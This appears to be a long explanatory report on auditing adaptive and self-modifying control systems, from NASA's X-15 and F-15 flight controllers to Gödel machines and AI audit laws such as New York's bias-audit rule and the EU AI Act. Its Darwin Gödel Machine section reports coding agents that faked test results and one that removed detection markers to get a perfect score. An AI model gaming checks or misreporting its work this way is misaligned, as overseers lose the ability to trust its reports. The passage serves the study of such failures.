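Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, which the MH-96 had a known tendency to produce near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations. But several of the causes lay outside the controller. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because they did not class it as critical to flight. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also identify instrument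 failures and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. An audit of the control software alone would not have covered most of these causes.

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what difference a proof would have made. They simulated the 1967 flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, and the MH-96 lost control much as it had in the real flight. Their controller, which accounts for the actuators' known limits and caps its adjustable parameters, completed the flight. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

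That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The 80% loss is an assumption about what the electrical fault did, chosen because it could explain the crash. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking early in the flight or Adams's recovery from the spin. It also replaced the pilot with a simple control loop, which left out the confusing display and the ground controller's reassurances. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, more cautiously present the exercise as "how and what if" scenarios.

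### A neural network on an F-15

NASA later put a neural network into the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter to try to build an aircraft that stays controllable after damage its designers had not anticipated. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports the 2006 flights, in which the network learned in the air while the flight control system simulated failures.

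The NF-15B's conventional controller used a simple model of the aircraft to decide how to move the control surfaces. It then compared the resulting motion with a reference model, which describes how an aircraft with good handling would respond. When the two differed, a neural network added a correction. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* lists only seven weights for pitch. The learning rule ran 80 times a second and changed each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplied. A damping term pulled the weights back towards zero.

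The flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single research computer, so NASA surrounded it with safeguards.

- A dead zone stopped the network from learning from small errors. Engineers set it at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated, moderately aggressive flying without failures.
- Fixed limits capped the size of each weight.
- A "floating limiter" checked the network's commands. If a command crossed the outer limits, the research system switched off at once. Inside them, a narrower window slowly followed the command, so the network could make small quick corrections or large slow ones. A command that pressed against the edge of the window for too long also switched the system off.
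- The pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

The floating limiter is a safety cage of the kind TR 5469 recommends, and an auditor could test it without understanding the network's weights. But it limited only the size and speed of the network's commands, and unusual combinations of control surface positions can overload an airframe even when each command is acceptable. NASA tried to add an onboard monitor for structural loads, but the flight computer had too little memory. The team therefore flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads within 70% of the design limit, though aileron loads still reached 84% a few times.

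In one group of tests, engineers made the aircraft less stable by altering the response of its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wings. Bosworth measured how far the gain of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The results below are converted from decibels to percentages.

| Canard setting (normal is 1.0) | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Tolerable fall in gain, network on |
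|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |

The network clearly helped, most of all with the most severe failure. But Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate these margins, and he fixed them, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, at their average during the test manoeuvre. In flight the weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, one weight reached its limit and the loop's gain kept rising. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but with less protection against too much gain. The learning rule received no measure of stability, so it would react only once oscillations began.

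In another group of tests, engineers locked the left half of the horizontal tail, and pilots scored the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With the tail locked two degrees from its normal position, one pilot's score for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2 when the network was on. The other pilot also gave a 3 without the network, but with it he scored sideways control at 7, because his corrections set off a rolling oscillation. Most of the trouble came from one weight in the pitch network that fed rolling motion into pitch. The roll network could have compensated, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, a safeguard against learning too much, so it learned nothing from them.

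### What certifiers still lacked

In the F-15 tests, two pilots flying the same task with the same simulated failure produced different weights and so, in effect, different controllers. An assessor therefore could not easily tell which version of the aircraft the results described.

Certification of civil aircraft software relies on DO-178C, industry guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. Developers trace the code to written requirements, test it against them and show that the tests exercised the code. This works well for the learning rule, which is a few fixed lines of code. It gives much less assurance about the weights the rule will produce after an hour of turbulence, because a test can exercise every line while covering only a tiny fraction of the possible weights.

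In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), NASA's Stephen Jacklin wrote that the field lacked a certification plan or process guide, tools for analysing stability and convergence, and measures of performance in abnormal flight. Engineers working on the F-15 lacked one such measure, an established criterion for how much pitch and roll may disturb each other. The FAA report *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016) examined how software that changes its behaviour in use could satisfy the DO-178C guidance.

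NASA has also used adaptation in a narrower role. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall describe the baseline control design of its Space Launch System rocket, in which an adaptive component adjusts the response of a conventional controller. An assessor can examine the conventional controller by familiar methods and then ask how much the adaptive component can change its response.

### A stability proof in four lines

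Control engineers can prove properties of a system whose parameters are still changing. The method goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control* (2024) teaches it before introducing any adaptive controller.

Let x be the error, the amount by which a quantity such as an aircraft's pitch rate differs from its desired value, and let x' be the error's rate of change. The controlled system, which engineers call the plant, follows the first equation, where a is an unknown constant and u is the controller's action. If a is positive, the error grows unless the controller acts.

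x' = ax + u

u = −(b + k)x

b' = gx²

The number b is what the controller has learned, k is a fixed extra gain, and g is the speed of learning. Both k and g are positive. While there is any error, b rises and the controller pushes harder.

The proof uses a quantity V that combines the present error with the gap between b and a:

V = x²/2 + (a − b)²/(2g)

V is never negative. Its rate of change is

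V' = xx' − (a − b)b'/g

= (a − b − k)x² − (a − b)x²

= −kx²

The unknown a has cancelled out. Since V' is never positive, V cannot grow, and so x and b both stay within bounds. And since V cannot fall below zero, the total of kx² over all time is finite. An error that kept returning to some fixed size would make that total infinite, because x cannot change abruptly. The error must therefore settle to zero. (Barbalat's lemma is the formal version of this last step.)

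The proof does not show that b finds a. For this system the final value can be worked out exactly. If x and b start at x₀ and b₀, then b ends at

a − k + √(gx₀² + (b₀ − a + k)²)

With a = 1, k = 2, g = 1 and b₀ = 0, a starting error of 1 gives a final b of 0.41, and a starting error of 3 gives 2.16, even though the plant is the same. Learning stops when the error is gone, whether or not b is right, so an auditor who reads the final b learns more about the system's history than about the plant.

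The proof also does not guarantee that the error stays small before it settles. With a = 3, k = 0.5, g = 0.01 and b₀ = 0, an error that starts at 1 climbs to about 25 before it settles. An aircraft that breaks up at an error of 10 would be destroyed before then, even though the theorem is true.

The proof also assumes that the equations describe the whole plant. Suppose the controller's commands pass through two actuator stages that the designer left out of the equations, each with a lag of a tenth of a second. With a = 1, the system is now stable only while the total gain b + k stays below 16.2. If a steady wind of strength 1 also pushes on the aircraft, the error never quite reaches zero, so b keeps rising. With the same k = 2, g = 1 and b₀ = 0, the total gain passes the limit after about 20 minutes of apparently good control.

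Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in the early 1980s that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could fail this way. The F-15's dead zone, damping term and weight limits, and the parameter cap in the redesigned X-15 controller, are standard defences against such drift. An auditor reviewing a developer's stability proof should therefore spend most of the time on its assumptions, especially the delays, disturbances and limits that the equations leave out.

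### Machines that prove their own rewrites

The F-15's network could change its weights but not its learning rule, its dead zone or the limiter. A program that can rewrite its own code may be able to change all of these, and then no fixed set of equations describes it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one program for its ordinary task and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment and a utility function, which scores outcomes. The second program searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would yield more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the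 proof search.

Because each proof also covers the option of waiting for something better, Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal relative to its axioms and utility function. If either is mistaken, a rewrite can meet this standard and still be a bad one. For example, if an axiom omits a second route to the mail server, the office agent could prove that a rewrite leaks nothing even if it leaks through that route, just as the missing actuator lags spoiled the stability proof. Useful rewrites of realistic software are also extremely hard to prove beneficial. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some beneficial rewrites have no proof in the system, and the machine would have to pass them over.

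*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a further difficulty. A tiling agent approves successors that are similar to itself and have the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe, and that it is meant to build a successor that works the same way. The agent cannot foresee every action the successor will take, so it tries to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe in T is safe.

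Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents an agent from proving in general that a successor using the same theory will prove only true statements. Under the theorem, if a consistent theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. If T proved that conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can show that a successor using a weaker theory is reliable, but that successor must choose a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give technical ways around the obstacle but say that these only partly resolve the puzzle, and they leave open the case of agents that reason with probabilities.

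How much this obstacle matters for an audit is debatable. It arises when an agent must trust a successor's future reasoning in general. A developer who only wants to know whether next month's office agent can get past the permission check can find out by examining the check.

Another limit on outside auditors is that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send out the salary table. If such a tool existed, one could take any program that sends nothing and add a line at the end that sends the table. The new program would leak the table if and only if the original finishes, so the tool could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Henry Rice extended the argument in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

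These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a developer can still prove a property of one program and can choose a design that makes the proof easy. The permission check's fixed list of actions already helps, provided that its code has no loops that could run forever. Alternatively, the rules could require a proof for each rewrite, checked by a small program that never changes. The system would then reject any rewrite without a proof, including some that are safe. That is acceptable for a permission check, but it would probably block every update to the language model, since nobody has a proof that covers the content of what such a model writes.

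### Early proposals for review boards

Some researchers wanted outsiders to examine such systems before anyone built them. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, proposed review boards modeled on the ethics boards that review medical research. A board of AI experts would decide whether each proposed project was AI for a limited task or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Projects that might lead to AGI could face supervision, loss of funding or a ban, while work on safety measures could continue.

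*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, discusses this alongside other proposals. The legal scholar Richard Posner had suggested a US federal board with the power to forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson had proposed an international treaty under which states would regulate or suspend a field of research once a body of experts reached a set level of concern. The survey also includes the objection that research could move to a country with looser rules or continue in secret, so a board would need wide international agreement. Another objection came from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who doubted that governments would act before an "AGI Sputnik", a public achievement that made the prospect of AGI hard to ignore.

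Another weakness of the proposals, for an auditor, is that the research plan for a self-modifying program describes only its first version, and the versions that matter come later. By contrast, a medical ethics board can judge a drug trial from its protocol because the protocol fixes most of what will happen. The proposed AI board would also have had to sort projects by where they might lead, which experts disagreed about. It was to examine research plans, with no stated access to code or later versions, so the idea is closer to a research licence than to an architecture audit. Its lasting contribution is the principle that someone outside the project should be able to refuse permission before the work goes ahead.

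### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built a self-rewriting system that does not rely on proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own source code and keeps the edits that do well in tests. The edits change the harness around the language model, including its tools, its prompts and the steps it follows, while the model itself stays frozen.

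In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests an improvement, which the parent then makes to a copy of its own code. The new version attempts the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even when it scores lower than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one several steps later.

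After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were mostly ones a human engineer might make, such as finer control over viewing and editing files, or generating several solutions and choosing among them. Versions of the experiment without the archive or without self-modification did worse.

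The researchers kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded the ancestry of every version. Some agents falsely reported that they had run tests on their code, and wrote fake test results. The researchers then set the system to reduce this behaviour, using markers in the logs to detect it. One version obtained a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The false reports were still there, but the detector could no longer identify them. The researchers could find the edit responsible because they had the full ancestry records.

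The incident resembles the masked oscillation on the X-15, in that the controlled system could affect the signal used to control it. The architectural remedy is to keep the tests, the markers and the scoring code where the agent cannot write to them, which an auditor can confirm by checking file permissions.

Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If each of 80 useless edits has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%. *SGM: A Statistical Gödel Machine* (2025) sets one error budget for the whole series of edits and accepts an edit only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of error within that edit's share. A 5% budget split evenly over 80 edits would allow each useless edit about a 0.06% chance of passing, so each edit would need far more test data. The guarantee covers only the measured score, so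 an edit that truly raises the score but also opens a new route for salary figures would pass.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), co-authored by Schmidhuber, reports that the benchmark score of one version of a self-modifying system is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Its method therefore chooses which versions to modify further by their descendants' results. The finding also matters for safety, because a good result for the current version is weak evidence about the version it will produce next.

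### What an auditor can still check

Without a general proof, an auditor can still examine how the system changes and the parts that stay fixed. Suppose the developer now lets the office agent rewrite its own prompts and tools overnight. The auditor can check four things by ordinary inspection.

- Which parts may change. The auditor lists everything the agent can write to and tries to alter the rest. The filter, the permission check, the test suite and the logs should all resist. Long-term memory belongs on the list of changeable parts.
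- Who approves a change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, no person approved each edit before the system kept it. If the office agent's developer requires a signature, the auditor can compare the log of changes with the signatures and look at how long reviewers spent. A person who approves 200 edits in ten minutes is not reviewing them.
- What is re-tested. The tests should cover the whole system after each change, including behaviour the change was not meant to affect, as the F-15's roll oscillation showed. Some should be secret from the agent and absent from its selection process. A pre-approved change plan can list the tests.
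- Whether changes can be undone. The auditor can ask the developer to restore last week's version and time it. Restoring the code is not enough if the memory still holds notes that the bad version wrote, and nothing recalls an email that has already gone out. Actions of that kind need a check before they happen. The developer should also test the switch to the older version while the agent is busy, much as NASA's pilots disengaged the F-15's network in the middle of hard turns and rolls.

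## Audit frameworks for algorithms and language models, 2016 to 2025

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency to approve AI systems. Developers could sell a system without the agency's approval, but they would face much heavier liability if it caused harm. The review boards that researchers proposed in the early 2010s, by contrast, could have stopped a project.

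### Certification in exchange for limited liability

Scherer's agency would publish certification standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control. The developer would first test the system in a closed environment, for example on computers without a network connection. The developer would then give the agency the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in the tests, the results, and any other information relevant to safety. The agency's staff would run their own tests before deciding whether to certify the system.

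Internal design was therefore fully in scope, and the last item on Scherer's list is broad enough to include a trained model's weights. The agency could also limit a certificate to certain settings or make it conditional on safety procedures. For example, it might approve the office agent only for companies that keep the permission check switched on.

The incentive to apply for certification comes from the liability rules. A victim of a certified system would have to prove that someone was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If the system were uncertified, the victim would only have to prove that it caused the harm, and could recover the full amount from any company that helped to develop, distribute, sell or operate it.

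Suppose the office agent causes about $1 million of harm a year, and victims can prove negligence for 30% of it. The developer pays $1 million without a certificate and $300,000 with one, so a certificate is worth having if it costs less than $700,000 a year. But a certified developer saves nothing by preventing the other $700,000 of harm, so the agency's review has to ensure that it takes the precautions liability no longer encourages. Liability also provides a weaker incentive for very large harms, because a company with $10 million in assets cannot pay $1 billion with or without a certificate.

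Scherer expected parties to dispute whether the system that caused the harm was the certified version. A court would then look for the point at which the system had departed from the certified design, and use it to separate the companies with limited liability from those without. New versions would go through a shorter review, perhaps modelled on the US procedure for generic drugs. This review might handle the office agent's monthly update, but the agent's memory is harder to review because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

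Scherer also doubted that such an agency could easily hire the right people. When a technology is new, the few specialists who understand it can earn more in industry, and experts on one generation of AI may struggle to assess the next.

Andrew Freedman, quoted in MeriTalk, favours a milder version of the liability idea, in which a developer could use an optional certificate in a negligence case to show that it had met a standard of care. This would probably give developers less incentive to get certified than Scherer's scheme, which also imposed greater liability on those who stayed uncertified.

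### Oversight before, during and after use

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted outside review to continue after release. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017) describes three forms of independent oversight. Planning oversight takes place before anyone uses the system. Continuous monitoring takes place while the system is in use, much as the Federal Reserve monitors banks. Retrospective analysis takes place after a failure, and he models it on the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of American air accidents. He also asks how independent the reviewers would be, and whether they could demand evidence and enforce their recommendations.

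In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Ben Shneiderman compared review before use with zoning boards, which examine the plans for a house before anyone builds it. An inspector then visits the finished house and issues a certificate of occupancy. This comparison includes internal design in the review, and his paper *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls for independent review of design, operation and maintenance. But building inspectors work from a detailed building code, and nothing comparable existed for AI. The models underlying AI systems also change much more often than the foundations of a house.

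The three forms would catch different faults in the office agent. A planning reviewer could notice on a diagram that calendar invitations bypass the filter. Someone monitoring outgoing email would miss the leak unless they also watched the calendar. An investigator could reconstruct the leak afterwards, but only from logs the agent could not alter.

Shneiderman's later *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) divides the work into layers, in which the engineering team keeps audit trails and tests the software, while the organisation around it reports failures and near misses and runs internal review boards. In 2021 he published "Governing AI safety through independent audits" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University and other colleagues. According to the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*, the team came from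 government, industry and universities in six countries.

Falco and his co-authors wanted the auditor to examine a risk assessment made in advance, an audit trail recorded during operation, and the system's compliance with the rules of the jurisdiction where it runs. They saw this as a practical alternative to assurance that would be burdensome and impossible to enforce. These principles mostly affect the internal design indirectly. A good risk assessment has to describe the filter and what happens when it fails, but an auditor who only checks that the assessment exists may never compare it with the code. The audit trail affects the architecture directly, because the developer has to build the recorder into the system.

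### An internal audit in five stages

Outside auditors depend heavily on records that company staff have to make. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure that a company's own auditors could use to examine a product before release.

- Scoping. The auditors review the intended use, consider whom it might harm and confirm which of the company's principles apply.
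- Mapping. They identify who built what, interview the engineers and obtain an overview of the system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.
- Artifact collection. They gather design documents, architecture diagrams, model cards (which describe a model's performance and limits) and datasheets (which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains). If a record is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or write it themselves.
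- Testing. They try to provoke the failures on their list, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and put the records in a design history file, an idea from medical devices.

The paper applies the procedure to two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. About 78% of the people in its training images are 45 or younger, so the auditors might ask for more varied data before release, or for an opt-in screen. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the audit might delay or end the project.

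Architecture is clearly in scope. But the auditors are employees who judge the product by the company's own principles, so any weakness in those principles also weakens the audit.

Raji and colleagues also describe how auditors kept to manual procedures, working "around the computer", when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and a new anti-corruption law led companies to build more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems directly. An AI auditor with only black-box access is in much the same position as the auditors of the 1950s.

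### Separate audits for the company, the model and the application

A general-purpose language model makes the scoping stage difficult because nobody can list its intended uses. In "Auditing large language models" (2023), Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues divided the work into three kinds of audit.

A governance audit examines how the company developing the model manages risk, divides responsibilities and documents the development process. A model audit takes place after initial training and before release, and assesses properties such as robustness, truthfulness and information security. An application audit assesses whether a product built on the model has a lawful purpose and how it affects people over time. Each audit informs the others. For example, application auditors can use weaknesses found in the model to decide what to test, and an incident in an application may reveal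 a failure in the company's risk management.

This division suits the office agent's developer, which rents its model. The model's owner could commission a model audit and share the report. The application audit would cover the filter, the permission check and the memory, although it focuses more on purpose and effects than on how the parts connect. Both auditors could also miss a fault. For example, if the owner releases a model that writes numbers as words, the model auditor has no reason to object, and the application auditor may have tested the filter only on digits.

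### Where ForHumanity and ISO/IEC 42001 draw the boundary

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, writes criteria for certifying AI systems. Its scheme requires the audited company and the certifier to agree in a contract on a "target of evaluation". ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) gives an example of how to define this target, in which the company draws a diagram of how personal data enters, moves through and leaves the system, and marks where the processing begins and ends. The company also identifies the AI component and its position in the diagram. If it excludes a neighbouring system on which the processing depends, it must still show that system and justify the exclusion. The definition must not mislead the people whose data the system handles.

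Applied honestly, this procedure would expose the office agent's calendar gap, because salary figures are personal data and the diagram has to trace them to every point where they leave the system. The developer could put the calendar out of scope, but it would have to explain why. A supplier of an AI component needs its own certificate. The weak point is that the company draws the diagram, and an engineer may forget to include calendar invitations. This version of the procedure tracks personal data, so it gives less coverage to other hazards, such as an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

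The auditor's conclusion is either "compliant" or "non-compliant". Auditors may not advise the companies they audit, and they are liable if they falsely assert compliance. A company satisfies a "shall" criterion only by doing what it requires, but it can satisfy a "should" criterion by documenting why it accepted the risk of doing otherwise.

Audits under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, cover an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it manages its AI. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers. It must then assess risks and effects on people, apply suitable controls, audit itself and have its managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, including documenting a system's design and testing it, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

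A certifier may open the office agent's design file to see whether staff followed the documentation procedure, but the certificate covers only the procedure, and the filter itself could be useless. An advantage is that the certificate remains valid through the agent's monthly updates, normally for three years with yearly checks. A hospital buying the agent would need to know whether a certificate covers the procedure or the product, because "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" sounds like a claim about the product.

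ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001. The general rules for bodies that certify management systems already require impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for audit teams' knowledge of AI and for the length of audits. Certifiers had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before these rules existed.

### Whether to require audits before criteria exist

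In March 2024, after a public consultation, the NTIA published its conclusions on AI accountability. It wanted audits to check claims and risk reduction, the quality and origin of the data, and whether the company consults the people affected, monitors the system and deals with new risks. It also wanted someone with real authority and no direct part in the project to review it internally. The documentation of the system "and its components" has to be good enough for an evaluator to answer all these questions, and people should be able to ask whether the system's outputs are justified.

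None of the questions is directly about how the components connect. An auditor could still examine the connections by checking the developer's claims. For example, checking a claim that all outgoing text passes through the filter requires tracing every channel in the code.

NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible without agreed criteria for everything an audit might cover, and about whether to require them. Opponents cited the lack of standards and the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) also records the counterargument that this is small compared with the cost of developing a system. The software trade group BSA preferred compulsory internal impact assessments. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wanted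 developers of the underlying models to commission outside model and governance audits before and after release.

The evaluation organisation Apollo Research considers compliance audits ideal where possible but inappropriate in many areas while standards are still emerging, so it counts evaluations of dangerous capabilities as a form of auditing. ForHumanity argued that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, an audit should come as close as possible to a series of yes-or-no questions. This format protects the auditor, but it also favours checking whether a document exists over judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

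NTIA recommended that regulators require audits of designated high-risk systems where they have the legal authority. It said audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, limits and controls. This partly answers the objection that standards are missing, because auditors can use the developer's claims as criteria, but it does not help when a developer claims very little.

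One comment on hiring software opposed any outside audit requirement because no mature, accepted standards existed for measuring bias. New York City had been enforcing such a requirement since July 2023.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

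The audit consists mainly of one calculation, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the figure.

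This calculation does not cover the tool's internal design. A tool that selected candidates by lottery would be useless for hiring but would do very well in a bias audit, because its ratios would be close to 1 for every large group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's software and training data.

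The auditor may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because a single selection can change a small group's rate sharply. In a group of ten applicants, one more selection raises the rate by ten percentage points, which would change the ratio in the example above by 0.5. But the exclusions removed 20% of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, and most of the removed ratios concerned indigenous groups.

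For that study, 155 students searched for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from companies that recruit Cornell students, so it may not represent other kinds of work, and the students could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies.

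The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same tool does not, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

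The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That is a reasonable choice for an employer with bad results, because the city's fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case.

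Enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

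The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would let officials observe the tools' behaviour directly, but only on examples the employer chose, unless the officials brought their own.

### False credibility and the first auditors

The law professor Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu introduced the term "audit-washing" for audits whose weak criteria misrepresent a system's performance or risks. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2024) argues that current approaches to auditing can be actively harmful. According to the paper, internal audits easily become "safety-washing", external audits need credible standards, and standards written by industry lack credibility.

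New York's experience gives this charge some support. A job seeker who read the published reports would conclude that hiring software hardly ever disadvantages anyone, but the auditors' own accounts suggest otherwise. Each report may be accurate, but together they mislead because employers decide whether they need an audit and, in practice, whether anyone sees the result.

Defenders of early mandates reply that standards and auditors appear only once someone has to use them. The New York law offers some support for this. ForHumanity developed criteria for the audit it requires and a course to teach them, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audit criteria that practitioners built for the same law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, present software that runs the required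 tests and use the experience to identify faults in the law, including its demands on data and its choice of metrics. They work for a company that sells audits, which gives them an interest in more such laws but also first-hand knowledge of where this one fails. Wright and colleagues add that the law makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had kept its tools out of hiring for New York jobs.

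The reply is convincing about the existence of auditors but less convincing about their abilities. The New York law produced people and software for calculating impact ratios because it required those calculations. Someone with that training would not know how to test whether the office agent's permission check can be bypassed. A mandate requiring audits of a system's design would probably produce auditors who can read a design, though the early audits might be poor.

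*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* proposes a permanent board to keep audit criteria up to date, with continuing input from the people affected, as bodies in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting do. Such a board would need to learn from completed audits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors do not always have to disclose their reports, so public knowledge about how to audit grows more slowly.

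## Documentation and pre-approved changes in product law, 2019 to 2026

Most early audit frameworks let developers decide what to document, but product law is stricter. Anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union will have to keep a prescribed set of records, and in the United States the maker of a medical device can get later software changes approved along with the device. An auditor of the office agent would want both prescribed records and pre-approved changes, because the agent's records may not match the system and its model changes every month.

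### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It can also fall within one of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

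The office agent is a general assistant and fits neither list. The filter that protects salary figures isn't a safety component either, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, limits safety functions to risks to health, safety and property. If the developer also sold a recruitment version that ranks job applicants, that version would be high-risk because employment is on the Annex III list.

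Before selling the system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43 determines who carries out this conformity assessment.

- For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for the task. VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, explains that the notified body becomes compulsory when those standards are not available.
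- For the other seven areas in Annex III, the provider assesses itself.
- For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying standards, the manufacturer keeps the option, provided that it also applies standards covering all the AI requirements.

The recruitment version therefore reaches the market without outside examination. The developer writes the documentation, checks it and signs the declaration of conformity. Better standards will also reduce outside examination of biometric systems, because a provider that applies them in full no longer needs a notified body.

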